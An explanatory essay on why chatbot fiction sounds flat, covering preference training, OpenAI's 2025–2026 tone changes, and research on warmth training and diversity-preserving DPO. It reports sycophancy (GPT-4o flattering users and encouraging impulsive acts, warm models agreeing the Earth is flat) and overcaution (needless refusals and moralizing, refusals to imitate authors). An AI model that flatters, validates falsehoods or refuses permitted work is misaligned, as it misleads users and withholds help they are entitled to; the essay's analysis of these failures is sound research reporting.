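*Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, attributes the flatness to more than safety tuning. Branwen argues that critics who judge AI fiction by ChatGPT are judging a model that OpenAI made boring, partly through the narrowing caused by RLHF and partly by tuning it for commercial use and public relations. He writes that a reasonable person would expect a company to block pornography and drug recipes, but wouldn't expect the same product to struggle with a poem that doesn't rhyme.

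The rhyming problem is his best example, because nobody would call free verse unsafe. He suspects the problem came from the judges' tastes combined with the way models read text. A model receives words as tokens instead of letters, which hides much of their spelling and sound. Judges who couldn't get good rhymes from a model might still have rewarded poems that tried to rhyme.

Branwen also argues that a chatbot's stories can only set a lower limit on what its underlying model can do. That is sound, because a bad story might reflect the prompt or the training rather than the limits of the underlying model. But he then concludes that the underlying model must be much better, which doesn't follow from a lower limit. He offers as evidence his own GPT-3 fiction from June 2020, which he says still reads well. But published samples of this kind usually reflect a person's choices as well as the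 model's ability, as Vauhini Vara's essay does.

Better evidence comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), who had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compete with writers trained on master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers preferred the AI imitations to the human ones, but only after the models had been fine-tuned on an author's work, according to The Register's *AI does a better job of ripping off the style of famous*. The models could therefore learn to write much better prose than they produced by default. The result doesn't show which stage of training had made their default prose worse, because fine-tuning on an author's work can weaken tendencies from any earlier stage.

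Nathan Lambert, who has helped train the OLMo models, thinks developers could train a great writer but would have to go against much of how they train models now (*Why AI writing is mid*, Interconnects). Preference training has to balance helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other goals, and style tends to lose out because it is hard to measure. Developers also aim at an average user, though people disagree about what good writing is. People who write training examples are often paid per item, which gives them a reason to move on before an answer becomes rich or complex. Training also readily picks up simpler signals, such as length and flattery.

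Only one of Lambert's reasons comes close to being about safety. Developers train models to be neutral on sensitive subjects and to avoid strong opinions, but he thinks the best writing takes a clear position. So he expects a less restrained model such as Grok might write better. However, Grok 4 Fast played villains no better than the Claude models in Yi and colleagues' benchmark, although playing a character is a different skill from writing good prose.

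Lambert draws on experience rather than measurements, but West and Potts's poetry contests support part of his case, because a poem's originality had almost no relation to whether the judges preferred it.

He adds a commercial reason. Writing isn't a lucrative market, and no company is ready to give up performance in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. His example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI tuned only lightly. It wrote a little better, but OpenAI soon withdrew it as too slow and expensive. He thinks the best writer for its overall intelligence may have been the original Bing chatbot, because it had things it wanted to say. He doesn't recommend simply returning to base models, which he considers too unreliable. If he is right, a company that only deleted its safety examples would still have a dull assistant.

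### When ChatGPT stopped imitating authors

Companies also restrict creative writing for reasons that have little to do with harm to users. In July 2026, ChatGPT began refusing to imitate well-known authors. When Ars Technica asked for an opening in the style of Stephen King, ChatGPT offered "atmospheric, character-driven horror and small-town dread" but not his distinctive voice, as quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Direct Requests To Copy an Author's Style*. Hajdari (2026), in *Copyright win*, describes a similar test by Fast Company, in which ChatGPT declined to imitate John Steinbeck and, without being asked, wrote a 750-word story of the Depression based on his "broader qualities".

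The restriction seems to have widened within two weeks. *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (The Next Web, 2026) cites an audit of five chatbots, published on 15 July by the research outlet No Latency, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but not dead ones. By 27 July, Ars Technica found it was also avoiding requests to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (Moon, 2026) describes a test by Engadget a day later, in which ChatGPT replied that it couldn't closely imitate Agatha Christie because her works were still under copyright.

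Reporters suggested that OpenAI wanted to protect itself in court, where authors and publishers are suing it for training on their books. The motive is plausible because an imitation can infringe copyright if it comes too close to the original, even though American law protects particular wording and not general style. One complaint against OpenAI also mentions ChatGPT's ability to produce similar text. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this motive. It didn't answer Ars Technica's request for comment, and its December 2025 Model Spec had no such rule for text.

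A simple copyright rule doesn't fit all the tests, either. Dickens died in 1870, so his novels are out of copyright. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (2026) found that ChatGPT would still rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* in the style of Shakespeare or Christopher Marlowe. The model may have been applying a vague instruction inconsistently. The explanation ChatGPT gave Engadget is also weak evidence of the company's reasons, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a refusal without knowing why it was trained or told to refuse.

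Other companies set different limits. In No Latency's audit, Gemini imitated living authors without comment, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot did so with caveats, and Perplexity refused. These differences suggest that refusals come from company policy rather than from a limit on what the models can do.

The restriction removes a convenient way to ask for a voice other than the assistant's usual one. Writers can still describe the qualities they want without naming an author, though the result may be closer to the default. The refusals can't explain the dull prose that people complained about in 2023, but they may have made it harder to avoid. Users could also easily mistake legal caution for safety tuning, since both produce a polite refusal and a milder substitute.

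### Coding first, writing later

When users complained about GPT-5.2's writing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I think we just screwed that up", Geo News (2026) reported in January. He explained that the company had deliberately put intelligence, reasoning and coding first because it had limited capacity. He said later GPT-5 models should write much better than GPT-4.5.

Altman had little reason to invent a fault in his own product, so his admission is fairly strong evidence that GPT-5.2's writing had suffered. But it isn't a measurement, and he may have been responding to the same complaints as everyone else. It also doesn't explain why earlier assistants, which OpenAI built before it had these priorities, already sounded alike.

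By late 2026, some people were claiming that models had become worse at writing as they improved at coding and mathematics. Jared Friedman makes this claim in the Winter 2027 edition of Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, a list of ideas the investment firm would like to fund. He says current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025, and that the rewards used to teach coding "actively flatten voice and style". He gives no data, and as an investor looking for companies to fix the problem, he has a reason to present it as severe.

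If OpenAI merely neglected writing, as in Altman's explanation, it could improve its models' prose by giving writing more attention. But if coding rewards damage prose directly, as in Friedman's, every improvement in coding would tend to make the problem worse. Training with such rewards is a form of RLVR, which caused no further loss of variety in Li and colleagues' tests of OLMo. This is only weak evidence against Friedman's explanation, because commercial developers may now do far more of this training than the Allen Institute did.

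Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting *worse* at writing?*, repeats Friedman's claim and also reports a comparison by a company called Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT and counted the answers that contained "I'd". The share rose sharply in the newer models. Because every version got the same prompts, the count confirms that ChatGPT's manner has changed, but it doesn't measure quality. A model that says "I'd" more often may even sound less robotic, though more irritating.

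### Worse prose or tired readers?

Readers may also have grown tired of the prose without it getting any worse. They now meet the same dashes, neat contrasts and punchy last lines in emails, advertisements and web pages as well as in stories. Someone who recognises the style within a sentence may dislike a scene that would have impressed them in 2022. Branwen describes something similar on a smaller scale, writing that even good chatbot prose leaves him exhausted by the end.

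This explanation and typicality bias can both be true, because the judges who supply preference data compare a few answers at a time, while a regular user may read hundreds from the same model. A closing line that wins a single comparison can become unbearable after a user has read it fifty times. Preference training could therefore reward mannerisms that readers later tire of.

A blind test could help show whether the models' writing has declined or readers have tired of it. Researchers would give the same story prompts to models released in different years, using saved answers where a company has withdrawn the model. They would mix in stories by people and remove anything that identified the writer. Heavy users of chat assistants and people who rarely use them would then rate the stories. If the newer models write worse, both groups should prefer the older models' stories. If heavy users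 dislike the newer models' stories but occasional users see no difference, fatigue is the better explanation.

The two groups might differ in other ways, since heavy users may be more demanding readers. To control for this, the researchers could recruit only people who rarely use assistants and randomly assign half to read one model's stories every day for two weeks, while the other half read stories by various human authors. Everyone would then rate new stories by that model and by people. If the first half rated the model's stories lower than the second half did, but rated the human stories about the same, the difference would have to come from exposure, because both halves would be judging the same text.

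## Training for warmth, and the swings in ChatGPT's tone

Companies train assistants to be pleasant as well as careful. Training an assistant to be warmer can also make it sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear, even if it reduces lectures and flat prose. A sycophantic assistant is a poor creative partner because it praises bad ideas as well as good ones. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's tone many times since April 2025, often to correct the effects of an earlier change.

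### How a pleasant manner becomes a training target

A developer can reward a pleasant manner much as it rewards a correct answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores replies during reinforcement learning on several signals, including whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. Some of the evidence of what users like comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

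In an invented example, a writer shows the assistant a weak ending to the baker's story. A reply that explains the problem scores 0.8 on the developer's main signal and 0.4 on user approval. A reply that calls the ending a masterpiece scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 10% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. If it makes up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. A developer can therefore train an assistant to flatter writers without intending to, by giving too much weight to a signal that is usually helpful.

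Reward models can learn to favor agreeable answers from human judges who prefer them. Developers also write descriptions of the character they want and train the model to match them, but a model trained to validate people's feelings may start validating their opinions too. A company can also offer personality settings, which change the model's instructions without retraining it. These settings can lead to excessive praise, since an instruction to be friendly doesn't limit how much praise the model gives.

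Flattering a writer adds nothing to the scene, unlike accepting an offer. Telling the writer that the ashes in the bread are a stroke of genius interrupts the story much as a lecture would.

Constant praise is also nearly useless as feedback. If half of a writer's ideas are good, and the assistant praises 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, a praised idea has a 51% chance of being good, barely above the 50% chance for any of the writer's ideas. If a stricter critic praised 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, the chance would be 80%.

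### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. On 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

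In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a more specific explanation published on 2 May, it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without the extra reward.

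OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial was a poor safeguard, because people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

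OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as a reason to delay a release. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which could also discourage the mannerisms that regular readers tire of.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit. *Friend or Tool?* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) describes the new model's tone as "muted" and even "emotionless".

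OpenAI relented within a day. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did. On 13 August he said the company was making GPT-5 warmer, but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o" (Engadget, *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again*).

OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic April update more than three months earlier, so these users presumably missed a more balanced model rather than the sycophancy. They may have valued its playfulness, its familiarity or its apparent interest in their lives. Their protest can't show what most users preferred.

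### The case for restraint

Improvisers accept whatever a partner says because both know they are playing. The same habit in a chat assistant can be dangerous when the user is in real distress. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They claim that ChatGPT validated his thoughts of self-harm and encouraged him to keep talking. An agreeable assistant could plausibly cause the harm they allege.

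An engaging companion may also encourage dependence. According to Common Sense Media figures cited by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 72% of American teenagers have tried AI companions and 52% use them regularly, though these figures don't measure dependence or harm. The centre notes that friendliness increases engagement and revenue, so a company has a financial reason to keep its assistant friendly even when that is bad for some users.

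OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5, to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis services. Later that month, according to OpenAI's release notes, the company added guidance on delusions and mania to its Model Spec, along with a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section has the document's highest level of authority, so users can't override it.

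Such measures can interfere with fiction, where characters despair and believe things that aren't true. One of the comedians in the 2023 workshops had already seen an assistant mistake dark material for suicidal intent. The rule about real-world ties could similarly disrupt a romance in which the assistant plays a jealous lover who begs the user not to go out. The release notes don't report how often this happens.

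In a post on X on 14 October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT fairly restrictive because of mental-health concerns. He acknowledged that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental-health problems. He said the company now had better tools and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

Some false alarms are worth accepting, because a missed crisis could contribute to a death, while an unnecessary crisis message only spoils a scene. Knowing more about the user can reduce false alarms. In December, OpenAI published separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which ChatGPT should refuse immersive role-play involving self-harm, sex or violence. Adult writers need not face the same limits if OpenAI can tell them apart from teenagers.

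### A warmer GPT-5.1

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the Instant version as "warmer by default" and the Thinking version, which reasons before it replies, as more empathetic than before. As background to the release, Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that users were strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality and openly rebelled when it changed.

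One of OpenAI's examples shows how warmth can make a reply less accurate. A user who had spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting asked whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answered that most people probably didn't, because we tend to overestimate how much others notice. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered "no, they didn't", added that the user's colleagues probably respected them for carrying on, and ended with "Take a breath. You're good." The second reply is more comforting, but the model had no information about the colleagues.

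The company also expanded ChatGPT's personality settings to eight styles, including "Cynical" and "Quirky", the latter described as playful and imaginative. Some users could also adjust how warm and concise the replies were and how many emojis they contained. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said one default "clearly can't meet everyone's needs", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5*.

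The settings help a writer who is tired of cheerful replies. But Simo also said that the model has the same capabilities in every style and only the manner of its responses differs. A cynical ChatGPT may describe the baker's bread more drily, but the setting probably won't stop it from refusing a scene or make it more likely to invent the creditor.

### GPT-5.3 Instant and later corrections

OpenAI kept adjusting the tone in 2026. Its release notes describe five changes to its everyday models in a little over four months.

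| Date | Model | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone that adapts to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer dead ends, caveats and sweeping declarations |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer overlong or bulleted replies |

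The January change affected only the system prompt. The 3 March release matters most to writers because OpenAI presented it as a response to complaints about lecturing. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded preachy. It says the new model "significantly reduces" needless refusals and tones down moralizing introductions.

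In one of its examples, a user asks for help with the trajectory in "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant first said it couldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range, then offered several safer alternatives, including a version for a story, and asked what the calculation was for. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow, the arrow and the distance, and worked through a simple calculation. A novelist planning an improbable shot would prefer the second reply.

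OpenAI also admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings. It said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Less than four months earlier, the company had used a reply with nearly the same phrase as an example of GPT-5.1's empathy.

GPT-5.3 Instant still reassured users. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant began by saying that they weren't broken. OpenAI presents GPT-5.3 Instant's reply, which leaves out that opening, as an improvement. But further down, the reply says that dating there is harder for "high-quality people" and suggests that the user may not be the problem. The flattery is less irritating at the seventh heading than it was in the first line, but it has no more basis.

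OpenAI also claimed that the new model wrote better fiction and poetry, after Altman admitted that GPT-5.2's writing had suffered. It compared two poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last day at work. In the older model's poem, the mailman trembles "from the tenderness of leaving", while in the newer model's he has spent forty years carrying news of births, apologies, court summonses and postcards from beaches he never saw. The details make the second poem better, though it still explains its ending, in which the closing mailbox sounds like "something gentle ending". One pair of poems chosen by the company can't show how much the writing improved. OpenAI published figures for the reduction in factual errors but none for refusals, preachy replies or writing quality.

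SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less 'cringe' with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) reports that some users welcomed the model's directness, while others said it lacked GPT-4o's intimacy and called for the older model's return. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, four months after that model's release. Writers who get used to one model's manner may therefore lose it before they finish a novel. In July, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users as a model for complex work, and its announcement mentions coding, science and design but not conversation or creative writing.

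### What happens when researchers train only for warmth

OpenAI's updates changed many things at once, so we can't tell from them whether warmth itself causes sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of warmth.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. The conversations included factual questions, advice, technical problems, creative requests and refusals. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts unchanged. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reproduces those instructions, which told GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate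 the user's feelings and use "we" to create closeness.

The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning: GPT-4o itself, two Llama models, one from Mistral and one from Qwen. They asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They also added sentences in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the assistant or suggested a wrong answer.

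The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four subjects. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.4. The study's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe the worse cases. The next table shows how the gap changed with the user's message.

| Message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
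|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question from a user who admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| Question from a sad user | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between the rows may mean little. But sadness and false beliefs clearly made the problem worse. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model expresses sympathy and then agrees that the Earth is flat.

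Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

In the most useful check, the researchers rewrote the same replies to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained cold versions of Qwen, the larger Llama model and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. Further training on these conversations therefore didn't by itself cause the warm models' mistakes. But the cold and warm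 replies may have differed in more than warmth, and the researchers checked only 50 of the warm rewrites against the original replies to see whether GPT-4o had preserved the facts.

Telling a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. A personality setting could therefore make an assistant less accurate, although the experiment didn't test ChatGPT's own settings. Companies may also have better methods than SFT on rewritten replies. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. Good writing teachers would be another source of such examples.

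The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, so an assistant can become friendlier without becoming less cautious. But Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training can make models easier to trick into harmful answers. Neither result shows whether warmth training changes how often models refuse to write harmless stories.

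The experiment didn't measure feedback on fiction, which can't be checked against correct answers. The nearest evidence is an early finding that warm models agreed with users more than they should when giving personal advice. An assistant that agrees the Earth is flat to comfort someone would probably also tell an anxious novelist that a broken plot works. Writers who want criticism may be better off with a cold assistant, even if they would prefer a warm one for playing out a scene.

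### Training a whole character

Warmth is only one trait, and a developer can try to train a more complete personality. Anthropic's June 2024 post *Claude's character* describes using a form of Constitutional AI to try to give Claude traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. A curious assistant might make a better creative partner than a merely friendly one, since it would have a reason to ask what the creditor is owed. But Anthropic did not disclose the full method, so outsiders couldn't test its effects.

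Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version of character training. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven characters, including sarcastic, humorous, poetic, loving and sycophantic ones. One statement was "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They gave each character's statements to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which answered a set of prompts in character. The model in training answered the same prompts without the statements. They then used DPO to train it to prefer the in-character answers to its own.

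In the next stage, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 pieces about itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on this writing so that it would learn details of the character that the short description left out. They did all this with three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

To test whether the models had adopted a character, the researchers told each one to take on one of two randomly chosen traits without naming it, and had another model judge which it had picked. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. A single description can therefore make quite different models behave alike. If rival companies all describe a kind, thoughtful and curious assistant, that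 could be another reason their assistants resemble one another.

The wording of the description also affected how much a character flattered people. The "loving" character was supposed to validate feelings and offer hopeful support, while the "flourishing" one was supposed to tell hard truths and put humanity's wellbeing first. Both descriptions moved the models away from traits such as arrogance, but the "flourishing" description made the character less sycophantic. A developer who wants an engaging assistant can therefore reduce flattery by describing someone who is candid as well as kind.

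The trained characters tended to persist even when a conversation began in the original model's voice. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. A classifier then tried to identify the intended character from the continuation. It scored 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 after the DPO stage alone. This stability would help an assistant that always plays the same companion, but it might be a drawback for one that has to play a baker, a priest and a creditor in the same evening. Maiya and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models could still take on other roles.

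They report that the training did little harm to general abilities, apart from a deliberately malicious character that gave bad advice. The one other exception in their figures is Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character. The score fell almost as far, to 47.9%, with the character who was supposed to tell hard truths, so the drop may not be the loss of accuracy from warmth that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Llama's score hardly changed with the loving character, and Gemma's rose.

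Character training also barely changed the substance of a refusal in the researchers' main example. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model replied, "I can't help with that." The sarcastic version joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. The loving version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the poetic one said that rivers carve stone with patience as well as force. All of them declined to name a seller, which was reasonable here. If a model wrongly refused the baker's story, the same training might only make the refusal more colourful and, in the poetic version, add a moral.

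## Training and sampling methods that restore variety

Developers can widen an assistant's choice of plots by changing how preference training treats unusual answers, or how they sample words from the finished model. Giving the assistant a new character changes its manner but not its choice of plots. Researchers have tried both the training and sampling changes, mostly on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

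### Choosing rarer answers to train on

Developers often build preference pairs automatically. The model writes many answers to a request, a reward model scores them, and training teaches the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The other answers go unused, even those that score almost as well as the highest. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how the pair is picked.

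In the DivPO method, the developer sets a threshold ρ, a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Answers within ρ of the highest score form one pool, and answers within ρ of the lowest form another. The rarest answer in the top pool becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the bottom pool becomes the rejected one. The developer then trains the model on this pair with ordinary DPO. To judge rarity, the developer can use the probability the model gives each answer, count how often its words appear in the other answers, or ask another language model.

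Suppose a model writes these continuations of the baker's story, among others, and ρ is 25%. The scores and probabilities are invented.

| Continuation | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The baker confesses to the priest | 9.0 | 0.30 |
| The village demands more of the same bread | 8.6 | 0.20 |
| The dead man's creditor refuses toast | 8.2 | 0.05 |
| The baker wakes up, and it was all a dream | 3.0 | 0.25 |
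| The scene breaks off into a list of oven parts | 1.0 | 0.02 |

Choosing the pair by quality alone means preferring the confession and rejecting the oven parts. Training on that pair makes the model's most common continuation even more likely and discourages one it hardly ever writes. The scores span 8 points, so each DivPO pool covers 2. The top pool contains the first three continuations and the bottom pool the last two. DivPO selects the creditor as the preferred continuation because it is the rarest in the top pool, and the dream as the rejected one because it is the more common in the bottom pool. Training therefore makes the creditor more likely and the dream, a cliché the model overuses, less likely.

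Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on the assistant-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. One task was to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. After ordinary DPO on answers that the model kept generating during training, an average of only 8.5% of the names, cities and jobs were unique. After DivPO under the same conditions, the average was 54.1%, and a separate reward model scored the two sets of answers about equally. The average for GPT-4o was 1.2%.

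A second task asked for five words to use in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO gave 74.6% more variety than DPO, and quality fell by 6.4%. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the word "witness" appeared in 11 of the DPO model's 16 lists. The DivPO model used 58 different words across its lists, compared with 31 for DPO.

The paper's abstract describes that 74.6% as an increase in story diversity, but it comes from the lists of words. For whole stories, the researchers gave each model's lists to the original Llama, which wrote a paragraph from each one. The number of different words in the stories rose from 708 with DPO's lists to 814 with DivPO's, a 15% increase, while the quality score fell by about 2%. This gain is much smaller but still useful, and it shows the effect of more varied ideas on a model whose prose the researchers hadn't changed.

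### Giving unusual stories more weight

A developer can also keep every pair and make some of them count for more. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, did this with stories from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same writing prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. For a preferred story *w* and a rejected story *l*, DPO uses the margin

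*m* = β log[π(*w*)/π_ref(*w*)] − β log[π(*l*)/π_ref(*l*)]

which grows as the model comes to favour *w* over *l* more than the reference model did. The ordinary DPO penalty is −log σ(*m*), where σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^−*m*). Chung and colleagues multiply it by δ, the preferred story's deviation:

penalty = −δ · log σ(*m*)

The deviation is the story's average distance, in meaning or style, from the other stories written for the same prompt. The researchers rescale the deviations into weights, with the lowest set to 0 and the average to 1, so three stories might get weights of 0, 0.5 and 2.5. The model learns nothing from pairs where the most typical story was preferred, and most from pairs where the most unusual one was.

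They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in this way. Given the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", GPT-4o wrote four stories about a new ruler or manager who doubts himself. The Llama model's four stories were about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a family that hunts marine spirits, and a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage. On automatic measures, the best Llama version's stories were nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones, and their quality score was only slightly below that of the best commercial assistant tested. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that the method increased variety by 23% and reduced quality by 5%.

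Five of the researchers also compared summaries of the stories in sets of four, without knowing which model had written them.

| Question | Weighted DPO | GPT-4o | | Weighted DPO | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which set has the best story? | 68% | 24% | | 50% | 34% |
| Which set is more varied? | 100% | 0% | | 62% | 26% |

The comparison with ordinary DPO is the fairer test of the weighting, because both models learned from the same Reddit stories. The difference in quality between them was not statistically significant, and the judges often disagreed about which set was more varied. Much of the lead over GPT-4o probably comes from training on stories by many different people, because even the versions trained with ordinary DPO were more varied than the commercial assistants.

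The method needs several stories for each prompt. Quality dropped when prompts had at most four, perhaps because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat. On the same data, DivPO produced less variety than the researchers' own method, although its quality scores were often slightly higher.

### Rewarding novelty and surprise

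A story can differ from its neighbours without being original or surprising. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, therefore replaced δ with a weighted sum of four scores for the preferred answer:

penalty = −(λ_d·δ + λ_n·ν + λ_s·ξ + λ_q·γ) · log σ(*m*)

δ is again the answer's distance from the others. Novelty, ν, measures how much the spread in meaning among the answer's words differs from what is usual for the prompt. Surprise, ξ, is higher when another language model assigns the answer a lower probability. Quality, γ, is a reward model's score. All four range from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses the λ weights. With λ_d set to 1 and the other weights to 0, the formula becomes the one Chung and colleagues used.

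On its own, the surprise score would favour nonsense, since a random string of words is extremely improbable. The formula limits this risk by applying the scores only to answers that people rated above an alternative. The ratings come from a collection of more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as thinking of new uses for an object. At least two people rated the creativity of each response.

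That instruction to the raters may matter as much as the formula, because judges in West and Potts's poetry contests gave originality almost no weight unless asked about it.

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 42,000 English pairs. They report that the resulting models wrote more novel, varied and surprising answers than GPT-4o and than the same models trained with SFT or ordinary DPO, while keeping quality high. The tests included design problems and hypotheses as well as poems and metaphors, so the result is not specific to fiction.

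### Whether the stories really differ

Most of these gains depend on a program that measures how far apart two texts are in wording or meaning. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* builds such a measure into reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers, a program records how similar each pair is, and the determinant of the resulting table measures the group's variety. For two answers with similarity *s*, the determinant is

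1 × 1 − *s* × *s* = 1 − *s*²

Two near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, while two quite different answers with a similarity of 0.2 score 0.96. The score is for the whole group of answers, so a model can't raise it by repeating one strange answer.

But a model can change a story's contents and keep its structure. The bear prince and the president might both begin in doubt, suffer a setback and end with quiet hope, yet a program comparing subjects would score their stories as very different. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two structural patterns, the emotional arc of a story and the type of opening. Both still became uniform when the model was trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the data.

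### Why a higher temperature isn't enough

The simplest way to get more varied text is to raise the sampling temperature, a setting that many services let developers adjust. If the model gives the possible next tokens probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, a temperature *T* changes each one to

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. Higher values bring the probabilities closer together.

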